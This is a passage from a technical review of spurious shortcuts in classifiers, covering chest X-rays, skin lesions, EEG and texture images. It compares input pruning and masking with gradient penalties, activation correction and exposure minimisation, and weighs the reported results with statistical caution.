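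The accuracy a network can reach by guessing depends on class sizes as well as the number of classes. With nine classes, random guessing gives 11%, but if half the images belong to one class, always naming that class gives 50%. In *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification*, Dalal, Okonoda and colleagues (2026) tested trained networks on small patches, mostly background, from eight plant and farming datasets. Accuracy was above chance on six, but for some datasets unequal class sizes explained much of the excess. Balancing the classes in the test set removes this problem. A score slightly above chance is also weak grounds for pruning because above-chance scores are common. *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms* (2025) describes a comparison of object-recognition benchmarks in which small pieces of background were enough for above-chance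 accuracy on every benchmark.

Even if a network that sees only the region scores at chance, the region may still be useful, because a suppressor predicts nothing by itself. The rest of the image may still contain a shortcut. Sourget and colleagues also trained networks to detect glaucoma, an eye disease, from photographs with the optic disc hidden, and these scored close to chance. But networks that saw only the disc, the region that doctors examine, used a shortcut: they reacted strongly to the disc's size, which doesn't indicate glaucoma by itself.

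### Control regions and repeated training

Removing any region of the input and retraining can change accuracy, even if the region contains no artifact, for example by reducing overfitting when the training set is small. Comparing the effect of removing the suspect region with that of removing other regions of the same size separates this general effect from the effect of removing an artifact.

In the two-machine collection, pruning the last five points raises accuracy by 16 percentage points on one test and lowers it by 16 on the other. Pruning five other empty points changes neither score, and pruning five points from the middle, where the real signal lies, changes each score by at most 1 percentage point. The large changes are therefore specific to the last five points.

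The control must match the removed region in shape as well as size. In the bird photographs of Song and colleagues, for example, a strip along the border should be compared with another strip, not with the same number of scattered pixels. Position matters too, because removing a block from the centre of a photograph usually removes part of the subject. It is best to use several controls, including some from other areas that should contain no signal.

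Training results also vary by chance. *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025) compared whole X-rays with X-rays masked tightly around the lungs, using five matched splits of the data. With masking, the average AUC of a ResNet-50 fell from 0.794 to 0.786, with standard deviations of 0.004 and 0.008, so a single pair of runs could easily have shown a rise instead.

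When the two versions share splits and random starts, one should analyse the difference within each pair. For n pairs with mean difference m and standard deviation s, a 95% interval is

m ± t · s/√n

where t is 2.78 for five pairs. Suppose pruning changes accuracy by +1.2, −0.3, +0.8, +0.5 and −0.2 percentage points. The mean is +0.4 and the interval runs from −0.4 to +1.2, so the five runs don't settle whether pruning helped. For cross-validation folds the interval is somewhat too narrow, because the folds share training data.

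More runs can't make up for a small test set. Suppose that, on 1,000 test examples, pruning corrects 45 mistakes and introduces 30 new ones. Accuracy rises by 1.5 points, but the choice of test examples alone creates an uncertainty of about 1.7 points either way. For a new-source test, the number of sites also matters, because thousands of images from one hospital can't show how the effect varies between hospitals.

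### Reading the two tests together

In the table, "up" and "down" mean that the interval excludes zero and that removing the control regions didn't produce the same change. "Flat" means that the interval is narrow and close to zero. A wide interval that includes zero is inconclusive rather than flat, because the test was too small.

| Same-source test | New-source test | Most likely explanation |
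|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | The model was fitting chance patterns in the region, and pruning reduced overfitting. |
| Up | Flat | Pruning reduced overfitting, but other differences between the sources limit accuracy at the new one. |
| Up | Down | The region added mostly noise in the original collection but holds signal that the new source needs. |
| Flat | Up | The region held a shortcut that other inputs could replace in the original collection, or the new device produces values there that the model never saw in training. |
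| Flat | Flat | The region didn't matter, or the remaining inputs carry the same information, including any artifact. |
| Flat | Down | The region held real signal that other inputs could replace only in the original collection. |
| Down | Up | The region held a shortcut, and pruning removed it. |
| Down | Flat | The region predicted the label only in the original collection, and the model gained nothing elsewhere by losing it, perhaps because it relies on another shortcut. |
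| Down | Down | The region held real signal or a suppressor, or both sources share the same artifact. |

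## Did removing input regions improve results on held-out data?

Viviano and colleagues tested the claim directly on the task of detecting an enlarged heart in chest X-rays from two hospital collections, PadChest and one from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The average images of the two collections differed even far from the lungs, and earlier researchers who combined the collections had found high attribution on the patient's shoulder. These findings gave good reason to expect that a network would generalise better if it couldn't learn from the edges of the images.

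The training set had 5,542 images. In it, 90% of the patients with an enlarged heart came from PadChest and 90% of those without one came from the NIH. The 2,770 test images reversed this link between hospital and disease. This is better described as a reversed-link test than a full new-source test, because both collections appear in training. For comparison, the study also used training and test sets in which hospital and disease were unrelated.

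One group of ResNet-18 networks trained on whole images. A second group trained on images with all the pixels outside a central circle shuffled, in a new random order each time an image was used. Both groups were tested on whole images. This is masking during training rather than input pruning, because the networks still receive the outer pixels at test time.

A second task replaced the enlarged heart with pneumonia, and the hospital with the direction from which the X-ray was taken (front or back). It had 2,696 training images. The researchers shuffled everything outside boxes that experts had drawn around the signs of pneumonia.

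The table gives the AUC, which is the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen ill patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC below 0.5 means the network ranks such pairs wrongly more than half the time. Each figure is the average of ten training runs from different random starts, shown with the standard deviation between runs.

| Task | Hospital or view and disease | Trained on whole images | Trained with surroundings shuffled |
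|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | Linked, reversed at test | 0.70 ± 0.05 | 0.77 ± 0.09 |
| Enlarged heart | Unrelated | 0.93 ± 0.01 | 0.90 ± 0.01 |
| Pneumonia | Linked, reversed at test | 0.20 ± 0.03 | 0.56 ± 0.16 |
| Pneumonia | Unrelated | 0.76 ± 0.02 | 0.50 ± 0.02 |

In both tasks, masking raised the AUC when the link was reversed and lowered it when there was no link. We would expect this if the surroundings held both a shortcut and some useful information.

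Masking improved the heart result by 0.07, but if we treat the runs as independent, the 95% interval for that gain runs from about zero to 0.14. The network trained without any link reached 0.93, so masking recovered less than a third of the performance lost to the shortcut. This may be partly because shuffling destroys shapes but keeps brightness values, so if one hospital's X-rays have darker edges, they still do after shuffling. The hospitals' X-rays may also differ inside the circle, where the mask had no effect.

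Masking raised the AUC more on the pneumonia task, from 0.20 to 0.56, but it didn't produce a usable classifier. The ordinary network's 0.20 means that it mostly followed the view and was therefore mostly wrong. The masked network's 0.56 is hard to distinguish from guessing, given how much the runs varied. With no link between view and label, the masked network scored exactly 0.50, so it had learned nothing that worked on whole images. One possible cause is that the size or position of the shuffled area revealed the label during training, because healthy patients have no signs of pneumonia to draw a box around. The whole test images contained no such clue.

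### Which data decide when to stop?

In those experiments, the validation data also had the reversed link. Viviano and colleagues used that data to choose the training settings and when to stop training, so they tuned every network with some information about the test conditions. Someone who has only the training data can't do this.

They therefore ran a second version, with five runs per method, in which the validation data had the same link as the training data. They kept the learning rates from the first search, so some of that information remained. Because the validation data now came from the same source as the training data, the validation results also show how much masking reduces performance on data from that source.

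| Task | Validation data, same link as training | Test data, reversed link |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, whole images | 0.96 ± 0.00 | 0.64 ± 0.07 |
| Enlarged heart, surroundings shuffled | 0.93 ± 0.04 | 0.78 ± 0.03 |
| Pneumonia, whole images | 0.92 ± 0.01 | 0.37 ± 0.02 |
| Pneumonia, surroundings shuffled | 0.57 ± 0.12 | 0.43 ± 0.06 |

For the enlarged heart, masking lowered the same-source score by 0.03 and raised the reversed-link score by 0.14. This is the study's best evidence that masking a region can weaken a shortcut, because the runs varied less than those behind the main result. A developer who looked only at the validation score would have rejected the masked network. For pneumonia, masking lowered the validation score by 0.35, and the network still scored below 0.5 on the test.

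Viviano and colleagues recommend taking validation data from a different environment than the training data. This requires knowing only that the background conditions are likely to differ, not what the artifact is.

### Better maps did not mean better generalisation

The study also tested whether networks with more sensible attribution maps generalised better. For each test image, the researchers marked the highest-scoring pixels, using the same number of pixels as the expert's region. They then calculated the intersection over union, which is the area shared by the two regions divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap.

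On the reversed-link heart test, masking raised the AUC from 0.70 to 0.77, but the change in overlap depended on the attribution method. Overlap fell from 0.40 to 0.38 with the plain gradient and from 0.41 to 0.38 with occlusion, and rose from 0.33 to 0.38 with integrated gradients. The averaged maps even showed more attribution on the shoulder after masking. On the pneumonia images, the AUC rose by 0.36 while the gradient overlap fell from 0.10 to 0.07.

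Several other training methods in the study showed the same mismatch between overlap and AUC. The method with the highest AUC on the reversed pneumonia test, 0.68, had an integrated-gradients overlap of only 0.02, compared with 0.05 for the ordinary network. A method that penalises gradients outside the expert's region had the highest gradient overlap, 0.17, but its AUC was 0.49.

Map quality and generalisation were correlated in one case, a set of artificial images that the researchers drew. The network had to tell whether a picture contained one cross or two, and the position of a small box in one of the bottom corners indicated the answer. With 500 training images, ordinary networks learned to rely on the box and scored an AUC of 0 when its position was reversed. Across all the methods and runs, networks with better maps tended to have higher AUCs. The masked networks were an exception,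 because they learned to count crosses and passed the reversed test, but their maps still highlighted the box.

A network that never saw the box in training can't have learned to associate it with either answer. But its filters for the edges of a cross may still respond to the edges of a box, which is enough to produce attribution. Viviano and colleagues suggest that, in the X-rays, filters learned inside the circle can similarly respond to shapes outside it.

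The researchers note that they used small samples and very strong links, so attribution maps and generalisation might be more closely related in other settings. Their networks date from around 2020, but the more recent watermark experiments described earlier also showed a weak connection between attribution to an artifact and reliance on it.

### Cropping a surgical marker out of skin pictures

Removing a region can also help without retraining. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a melanoma classifier that had been trained on more than 120,000 images and was already approved as a medical device in Europe. The researchers photographed 130 lesions (23 melanomas and 107 harmless moles) before and after someone marked the skin with gentian violet, the ink surgeons use. They then cropped the ink out of the pictures by hand.

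| Version of the picture | Melanomas detected, of 23 | False alarms, of 107 moles | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| Marked | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Marked, then cropped | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

With the ink, the classifier raised false alarms on 41 more harmless moles. The lesions were the same with and without ink, so this is strong evidence that the classifier relied on it. Gradient maps also highlighted the blue marks. The researchers suspected that markings had been more common on melanomas in the training images. In the public skin archive discussed earlier, coloured markers appeared only beside harmless moles, so a classifier trained on that archive could learn to associate a similar object with harmless moles instead.

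Cropping reduced the false alarms to 3, 14 fewer than in the pictures that never had ink. Removing the ink can't explain that difference. The surrounding skin may have contained other misleading cues, or the lesion may have been easier to classify once it filled more of the frame. A person chose each crop, so automating the step might give different results. The study included only 23 melanomas, too few to show reliably whether cropping makes the classifier miss any. The 95% interval for the share it detects after cropping starts at 85.7%.

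The classifier itself didn't change, so it would still respond to ink that overlapped a lesion and couldn't be cropped out. The researchers advised keeping skin markings out of pictures meant for such a classifier.

### Removing the slowest changes in brightness

The input region that Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* was part of the spatial frequency spectrum, not an area of the picture. Any picture can be written as a sum of wave patterns, from a uniform tone, through slow changes such as shading across the whole frame, to fine detail. The researchers pruned the input in the strict sense by setting the slowest patterns to zero in both the training and test images, converting the results back to ordinary pictures and training a new network from scratch.

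The experiments used tasks in which the answer depends on fine texture, such as identifying tissue under a microscope, fabrics or types of ground. The wave patterns were grouped into bands of increasing frequency, and one more band was removed at a time. Removing the low frequencies raised same-source accuracy by up to 10 percentage points. As a control, the middle or high frequencies were removed instead, which made little difference and shows that the gain was specific to the low frequencies.

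The paper's detailed results show where most of the gain came from. The table gives accuracy on same-source validation data, averaged over twelve combinations of training settings for ResNet-50 and six for ViT-Small. ViT-Small is a vision transformer, a network that divides a picture into patches.

| Lowest frequency bands removed | Types of ground, ResNet-50 | Types of ground, ViT-Small | Colon tissue, ViT-Small |
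|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.4% | 57.5% | 78.5% |
| 1 | 76.0% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| 4 | 76.6% | 61.1% | 82.1% |
| 8 | 75.6% | 61.7% | 82.2% |

Removing the first band gave ResNet-50 almost all of its improvement. That band contains only the average value of each colour channel over the whole picture, so removing it is the same as subtracting each picture's own average colour, a simple and long-established way to prepare images. These networks evidently did worse when their input included the average colour. But for this task at least, the result is much weaker evidence about shading or other slow changes across the frame.

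Şirin and colleagues chose how many bands to remove using the same validation accuracy they report, which slightly biases the results in favour of pruning. However, they found similar patterns on separate test data, and the gain from removing the first band is too large and consistent to come from that choice. ResNet-50 improved under all twelve settings, but the transformer was less stable. Under one setting on the ground pictures, its accuracy fell from 60% to 35% with three bands removed, then rose to 62% with seven.

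### New conditions and different generators

The gains on altered or new data were often larger, though they depended on the type of change. Adding artificial fog to the test pictures lowered the accuracy of ordinary networks by up to 70 percentage points, and pruning recovered up to 40. Fog mostly changes the low frequencies, so a network that doesn't receive them loses less accuracy. Blurring damages the high frequencies, which pruned networks depend on more, and pruning sometimes raised accuracy on blurred pictures and sometimes lowered it.

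Two other experiments come closer to a new-source test. One used NICO++, a collection of everyday photographs grouped by setting, such as grass, water or autumn. In two examples, networks trained on four settings and tested on another gained 8 and 4 percentage points from pruning. In the other, a network learned to distinguish real photographs from pictures made by the image generator Midjourney, and was tested on pictures from a different generator, Glide. Pruning raised its accuracy by up to 25 points.

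On galaxy images and satellite images of land, pruning lowered same-source accuracy by about 1 point but raised average accuracy on corrupted images by 3 to 7 points. On CIFAR-10, where the shape of the object matters more, same-source accuracy rose by only 0.6 points.

### Did high attribution predict a gain?

Şirin and colleagues also measured how much a trained network's accuracy dropped when they removed each frequency band from the test images, a form of occlusion. Removing the lowest band caused the largest drop on both the ground pictures (28 percentage points) and the tissue pictures (24 points). Pruning that band and retraining helped in both cases, so choosing the band with the largest drop would have been right for these two datasets.

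On other datasets, strong reliance on low frequencies did not reliably mean that removing them would help. Networks trained on the satellite images relied even more heavily on the lowest band, but removing low frequencies slightly lowered their same-source accuracy. On photographs of clothing, convolutional networks and vision transformers both depended strongly on low frequencies, but removing them helped the two convolutional networks and hurt the two transformers. The researchers attribute this to the transformers' stronger preference for low frequencies, combined with backgrounds and body shapes that add a lot of low-frequency noise.

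They also tried five large pretrained networks, which they kept fixed while training a new final layer. CLIP on the ground pictures and CONCH on the tissue relied heavily on low frequencies, and their accuracy fell sharply without them. Hibou-L, another network pretrained on tissue images, also relied on low frequencies but lost almost no accuracy when they were removed. DINOv2 gained up to 1.5 points on the same-source data, while the much larger DINOv3 relied little on low frequencies and did not improve.

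Input pruning is harder to use with a fixed network. Retraining only the last layer doesn't change the features that the earlier layers extract, and pruned images are unlike any those layers were trained on. CLIP and CONCH may have done worse with pruning for this reason as much as because the low frequencies held useful information. This matters in practice because many developers now start from a pretrained network and can't afford to train one from scratch. A pretrained network isn't always necessary, however. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained from scratch on the tissue images improved from 84% to 88% with pruning, compared with 82% for CONCH and 90% for Hibou-L on unpruned images.

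### Keeping only the most relevant electrodes

Researchers who work with brain recordings usually remove the inputs with the lowest scores, as Zurada did. They want fewer electrodes, because each one takes time to fit, and they hope that dropping noisy ones will also improve accuracy.

In *Relevance based Channel Selection in Motor Imagery Brain-Computer Interface*, Nagarajan, Robinson and Guan (2022) used EEG recordings from 54 people who imagined moving their left or right hand. For each person in turn, they trained a convolutional network on 21,200 examples from the other 53. They scored the 62 electrodes by layer-wise relevance propagation on the training data, set the weights of the low-scoring ones to zero, and trained the network a little longer. Then they tested it on the person left out. This is a same-source test because the person was new but the laboratory, equipment and task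 were the same as in training.

With all 62 electrodes, average accuracy was 84.8%. The table compares three ways of choosing which electrodes to keep. The last column shows the average over ten random choices.

| Electrodes kept | Highest relevance | Largest weights | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 77.9% | 72.0% | 73.2% |
| 12 | 81.5% | 78.1% | 76.9% |
| 24 | 83.6% | 80.7% | 81.4% |
| 40 | 83.8% | 82.8% | 83.6% |
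| 60 | 84.0% | 83.6% | 83.9% |

With 24 electrodes or fewer, those selected by relevance score worked better than both random ones and those with the largest weights, so the scores were clearly informative. But no selection of any size beat the full set. Nagarajan and colleagues describe the result with 24 electrodes as not significantly different from the full set (p = 0.09), but this doesn't show that removing the other electrodes did no harm.

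Removing the electrodes may have lowered accuracy by less than the table shows. Accuracy fell by about 0.8 points when only the two least relevant electrodes were removed, and by about the same amount when two random ones were. Two electrodes out of 62 are unlikely to matter that much. The extra training after pruning, only five passes through the data, may have lowered accuracy slightly regardless of which electrodes were removed.

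Results also varied widely between people, which the average doesn't show. With 24 electrodes, results were better than with the full set for 18 people, the same for 9 and worse for 27, three of whom lost 15 percentage points or more. An electrode can be important for a few people even if it adds only noise for most.

When the researchers then adapted each network with some recordings from the new person, the full set of electrodes reached 85.8% and the best selection, which had 22 electrodes, reached 86.3%. The difference was not significant (p = 0.81), and 22 was the best of the 13 selection sizes they tried.

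This approach does not protect against artifacts, because it keeps whatever contributes most to the predictions, including artifacts that help the network. Most of the selected electrodes were over the areas that control movement, but for most people the selection included F9 and F10, which sit low on the sides of the forehead, near the eyes. The volunteers were looking at an arrow that pointed left or right, so eye movements picked up by these two electrodes could have helped the network, as in the dispute over F7 and F8.

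### Very few examples and thousands of inputs

Selection helped much more in a study with less data. In *BCI-sift*, Offenberg, Keller and colleagues (2026) introduced a software toolbox for choosing inputs from brain recordings and tested it on eight people with electrodes on the surface of the brain. Each person said each of 12 Dutch words ten times, giving only 120 examples per person. Guessing would be right about 8% of the time.

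Their main method was recursive elimination, which Ambroise and McLachlan also used on genes. It repeatedly deletes the input with the smallest weight in a linear classifier. The selected inputs were tested on held-out trials from the same person's recordings. The table gives the median accuracy across people.

| What the method could remove | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of electrode and frequency band | 19% | 67% |
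| Electrodes, using only the high-frequency band | 66% | 75% |
| Time points, using only the high-frequency band | 66% | 71% |
| Time points, when the time of speaking was unknown | 50% | 58% |

The increase from 19% to 67% is the largest in this section. But the next row starts at 66% without any selection, because the researchers used only the high-frequency band, which they already knew carries most of the information about speech. Automatic selection did about as well as using this prior knowledge. Choosing among electrodes then raised the median by 9 points, and results improved for all eight people.

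Elimination mostly kept time points shortly after the person began to speak, at 330 milliseconds on average. For three people with lower accuracy, it also kept 24% to 40% of the points between 1 and 0.5 seconds before speech, which should contain little useful information, compared with 4% or less for the three people with the highest accuracy. Elimination therefore seems less able to discard uninformative time points when the signal is weak, which is when it would be most needed.

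In another experiment, the researchers put back 32 electrodes that they had excluded by hand as noisy or dead. For the seven people affected, elimination raised median accuracy from 45% to 61%, and 30 of the 32 bad electrodes never appeared in a final selection. When the researchers excluded the bad electrodes by hand before running the elimination, the median was 67%. The 61% and 67% are only loosely comparable, because in the runs with the bad electrodes the researchers also subtracted the average of all the electrodes from each one, which spreads the noise of a bad electrode to the others. For the person with the largest share of bad electrodes (13%), accuracy fell from 25% to 21% after elimination, compared with 67% when the researchers removed the bad electrodes first.

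Offenberg and colleagues fixed the classifier's regularisation at a very weak setting based on their earlier work, and did not retune it after removing inputs. Stronger regularisation might therefore have produced some of the same improvement without removing any inputs.

### Less noise or a broken shortcut?

The table sorts the results by kind of test, then by training set size. "Attribution" includes classifier weights and relevance scores.

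| Removed | Training examples | Chosen by attribution? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Same-source test** | | | |
| Electrode and frequency combinations (Offenberg and colleagues) | About 120 per person | Yes | 19% to 67% |
| Electrodes (Offenberg and colleagues) | About 120 per person | Yes | 66% to 75% |
| Surroundings of pneumonia (Viviano and colleagues) | 2,696 | No, boxes drawn by experts | AUC 0.92 to 0.57 |
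| Edges of heart X-rays (Viviano and colleagues) | 5,542 | Partly | AUC 0.96 to 0.93 |
| 38 of 62 EEG electrodes (Nagarajan and colleagues) | 21,200 | Yes | 84.8% to 83.6% |
| Average colour, types of ground (Şirin and colleagues) | About 24,000 | No, by trying different amounts | 69.4% to 76.0% |
| **Reversed-link test** | | | |
| Surroundings of pneumonia (Viviano and colleagues) | 2,696 | No, boxes drawn by experts | AUC 0.20 to 0.56 |
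| Edges of heart X-rays (Viviano and colleagues) | 5,542 | Partly | AUC 0.70 to 0.77 |
| **New setting or generator** | | | |
| Low frequencies, everyday photographs (Şirin and colleagues) | Under 64,100 | No, by trying different amounts | Up 4 and 8 points |
| Low frequencies, generated pictures (Şirin and colleagues) | About 160,000 generated | No, by trying different amounts | Up by as much as 25 points |
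| **Artifact added to test pictures** | | | |
| Skin marker, no retraining | Over 120,000 | No, the ink was visible | False alarms from 58 to 3 |

The brain recordings are the clearest case of a gain from fitting less noise. The improvement appeared on test data from the same source as the training data, with about 120 examples and many more inputs than examples, and elimination first dropped the bands least related to speech. Nagarajan and colleagues had about 180 times as many examples from a similar kind of recording, and removing inputs brought no gain before adaptation. The regression formula predicts this difference, since keeping a useless input does less harm as the training set grows. The studies also differ in their classifiers, electrodes and whether the training set included the test person's own data, so sample size may not be the only reason.

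Masking the edges of the heart X-rays is the clearest case of weakening a shortcut. It lowered accuracy where the link between the edges and the label held, and raised it where the link was reversed. In the collections of replayed and synthetic speech, pruning similarly worsened results on most same-source tests but improved them at some layers on a new source. Cropping out the skin marker is a related case, although it only hid the marker from a classifier that still relied on it.

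Subtracting the average colour fits neither explanation well. It improved accuracy on the same source, and breaking a shortcut normally doesn't do that. Having fewer weights to estimate can't explain a gain of almost 7 points either, because the subtraction removed only three numbers from pictures with more than 150,000, and there were about 24,000 training images.

Şirin and colleagues call average colour a shortcut that harms performance even on pictures from the same source, and they cite theoretical work on how that could happen. A network learns easy features first. Once these let it classify most of the training pictures correctly, those pictures contribute little more to the gradient, and the network learns less about finer texture, which would have worked better on new pictures. Alternatively, brightness may vary so much for unrelated reasons, such as the weather, that the network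 has trouble learning to ignore it. Comparing training and held-out accuracy with and without the average colour would help decide between these explanations. If both networks fit the training pictures equally well and only the held-out scores differ, the network trained with average colour had learned something about colour that was true of its training pictures but of few others.

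## Can a model be made to ignore an artifact without cutting the input?

Input pruning discards any real signal in the region it removes, and it can't help when an artifact lies on top of the object. Researchers have therefore tried changing the model and leaving the input whole. They penalise the model's sensitivity to a region during training, correct its internal activations afterwards, or train it on examples in which the artifact no longer matches the label. Several of these methods avoid retraining the whole network. But they only weaken the artifact's influence, whereas pruning a region prevents the model from responding to it at all.

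### Penalising sensitivity during training

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added a penalty to the training loss. A person marks the inputs that should not matter, setting Aₙᵢ = 1 if input i is irrelevant in example n and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

−Σₙ log pₙ(correct class) + λ₁ Σₙ Σᵢ (Aₙᵢ · ∂/∂xₙᵢ Σₖ log pₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ²

where pₙₖ is the probability of class k for example n, and θ stands for the network's weights. The first term rewards correct answers and the last is an ordinary ridge penalty. The middle term grows when the output is sensitive to a marked input. Ross and colleagues chose a soft penalty over removing the marked inputs because the person marking them might be wrong.

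One experiment used handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. An ordinary network scored 55% on the test, compared with 96% for the same design on digits without squares. Penalising sensitivity to the squares brought accuracy back to that level. Cutting off the corners would probably have worked too, since the digits rarely reach them.

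The strength λ₁ is hard to choose because a weak penalty scores better on validation data from the same source as the training data. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms of the loss are about equal. In their experiment, changing λ₁ by a factor of ten made little difference, but a far stronger penalty left the network's accuracy at chance.

They also tried using attribution to choose the region to penalise. After training a network normally, they marked every input whose gradient was at least 67% of the largest one for that example, then trained a second network with a penalty on those inputs. One round was enough to restore accuracy on the digits with grey squares. But the procedure penalises real signal as readily as artifacts, so an expert has to pick the sensible model from the series that repeated rounds produce.

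GradMask, a later method for two classes, penalises the difference between the class scores z₀ and z₁:

λ · ‖(1 − m) · ∂|z₀ − z₁|/∂x‖

Here m is 1 inside the approved region and 0 outside. In a linear model, this penalty shrinks the weights outside the region, and a strong enough penalty amounts to input pruning.

With two classes, the derivative inside the Right for the Right Reasons penalty is (1 − 2p₁) · ∂(z₁ − z₀)/∂x. This is zero when p₁ is 0.5, so the penalty, unlike GradMask's, is weakest on the inputs the classifier is least sure about, where an artifact could most easily change the predicted class.

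Viviano and colleagues compared both penalties with shuffling the surroundings on the X-ray tasks where the link between disease and hospital or view was reversed at test time. They also tested their own method, ActDiff, which penalises the distance between the network's internal activations for the whole image and for the shuffled one. The table gives the AUC.

| Training method | Heart, link reversed | Heart, no link | Pneumonia, link reversed | Pneumonia, no link |
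|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Surroundings shuffled | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Right for the Right Reasons | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.75 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.60 |

GradMask's gain of 0.04 on the heart task is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about zero to 0.08 if we treat the ten runs of each method as independent. Right for the Right Reasons clearly did worse than ordinary training there. Its weakness near p₁ = 0.5 may be one cause, and the penalty's strength may be another. Viviano and colleagues searched values only up to 10, while Ross and colleagues mostly used 1,000, but the two groups may have scaled the penalty differently.

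The penalties did have one advantage over shuffling, which was that they lowered the score by at most 0.01 when the surroundings had no link with the disease. Shuffling lowered it more on both tasks. ActDiff did best on the reversed pneumonia test, but it did badly on both tasks when there was no such link.

Both penalties can also miss an artifact if the score is flat around pictures that have it and around pictures that don't, because the gradient is then close to zero on every training picture.

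### Removing an artifact from the activations

Once someone has identified an artifact, it's possible to correct a trained network's activations. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, start with pictures of one class, some with the artifact and some without. They train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart from the activations at one layer. Its weights, scaled to length 1, give a direction v that stands for the artifact. Their projective method, P-ClArC, then inserts a step after that layer:

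h(a) = a − v · vᵀ(a − z)

The step replaces the activation's component along v with that of a reference point z, normally the average of the clean examples, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

We can apply this to the invented two-machine laboratory, using the trace itself in place of the activations. Suppose an engineer tells us that the ward machine shifts the last five points equally. Then v is 1/√5 at each of those points and 0 elsewhere. If z is the average of all traces, the corrected classifier is right 74% of the time on every test, the same as after pruning, and it needs no retraining.

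However, the result depends on the reference point z. If z is the average of only the traces without the offset, the scores of ill people fall but the cut-off does not change, so the classifier misses about 91% of them. Anders and colleagues describe this shift and suggest correcting it by including examples with the artifact in the average.

Estimating v from this laboratory's data would fail, because every ill person has the offset and no healthy person does. Comparing traces with and without the offset would also compare ill people with healthy ones. The estimated direction would therefore contain the real signal, and removing it would reduce the classifier's accuracy to chance. Avoiding this requires examples of a single class both with and without the artifact.

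The augmentative version, A-ClArC, adds the artifact to training images of other classes, either by pasting it in or by shifting the activations, and continues training. Anders and colleagues tested it on digits by colouring 20% of one digit's images. Some networks fell from about 99% accuracy to as low as 10% when every test image was coloured that way. After A-ClArC, all of them scored nearly as well on coloured images as on ordinary ones.

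On ImageNet, pasting in the artifact clearly helped with Chinese characters across pictures of cartons and with a jigsaw pattern, but it hardly helped with a small watermark on garbage trucks or with rounded picture corners. Accuracy on unaltered validation pictures didn't visibly fall.

In a skin lesion classifier, P-ClArC was used to suppress the influence of coloured patches that appeared only beside harmless moles. Shifting the activations at one layer along the patch direction v lowered the average probability of the correct diagnosis from 0.97 to 0.30, and projecting out v restored it to 0.96. This is weak evidence that the method works on real patches, because the same direction was used to lower the probability and to restore it, and the images came mostly from the training data. However, when the projection was applied at a deeper layer, relevance maps for images with real patches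 showed less relevance on the patches and more on the mole.

In a test on photographs of faces, the direction for shirt collars also captured uncovered ears, and the correction lowered overall accuracy. Anders and colleagues write that P-ClArC won't improve generalisation, because the network can't adjust its weights to use other features. They see it more as a way to estimate how well a model performs without the artifact.

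### Shrinking responses absent from vetted data

The ClArC methods need examples of the artifact, but someone who downloads a pretrained network may have none. In *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023) assume this person has a few hundred pictures on which both the predictions and the attribution maps look right. Their method, exposure minimisation, weakens any response that the network doesn't use on these pictures.

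Take a unit with activation a and an outgoing weight w_old. The new weight w should keep the unit's contribution on the vetted pictures but otherwise be small, so it minimises

E[a²] · (w − w_old)² + λw²

where E[a²] is the average of the squared activation over the vetted pictures. Setting the derivative to zero gives

w = w_old · E[a²] / (E[a²] + λ)

The factor is the same for all the unit's outgoing weights, so it's simpler to multiply the unit's activation by it. With λ = 0.1, a unit with a mean square of 1 keeps 0.91 of its activation, while a unit with a mean square of 0.01 keeps only 0.09. A unit that is never active on the vetted pictures has its activation set to zero.

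This works poorly if the same units respond to both the object and the artifact. Suppose the object makes two units rise and fall together, while the artifact raises one and lowers the other. If each unit has a mean square of 1 on the vetted pictures, the rule keeps 0.91 of each unit's activation, including its response to the artifact. Linhardt and colleagues therefore also apply the rule to combinations of units, which they find by principal component analysis. In this example, the sum of the two units (divided by √2) has a mean square of 2 and keeps 0.95 of its activation, while their difference has a mean square of zero and is removed.

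In the first experiment, a three-pixel mark appeared in the corner of 70% of the training pictures of the digit 8. The original network lost about 30% of its accuracy when every test picture carried the mark. After refinement with 700 clean pictures per digit, all the refined models stayed within 4% of the original clean accuracy. Even networks simply retrained on the clean pictures did this, so the artifact was easy to remove.

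In a harder test on skin lesions, the researchers pasted a coloured patch onto every test picture. Applying the rule to combinations of units raised accuracy on these pictures by more than 10 percentage points over the original network, without reducing accuracy on clean pictures. Retraining on clean pictures barely changed accuracy on the patched ones.

The method failed on a border artifact. About 3% of ImageNet's mountain-bike pictures have a grey border, and Linhardt and colleagues tested whether pretrained networks could tell mountain bikes from tandems when every picture had that border. None of the methods they tried beat the original network. They suggest that the border had only a small effect, so reducing that effect did not make up for the general accuracy lost through refinement.

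The same rule can work on text. In one experiment, a quarter of the positive film reviews in a training set contained the added sentence "But that's just my unrefined opinion". The resulting classifier was 92.4% accurate on ordinary test reviews, but only 50% accurate when every review ended with the sentence. After refinement, it was 90.1% accurate on the ordinary reviews and 88.8% accurate on those ending with the sentence.

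### The cost in clean accuracy

The refined review classifier lost 2.3 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary reviews and gained 38.8 on altered ones. Someone using the method sees only the loss, because the vetted data doesn't contain the artifact. Linhardt and colleagues therefore limit the loss by choosing the strongest shrinkage that lowers validation accuracy by no more than a fixed amount. They used 5% in their main experiments and suggest a limit between 1% and 5%.

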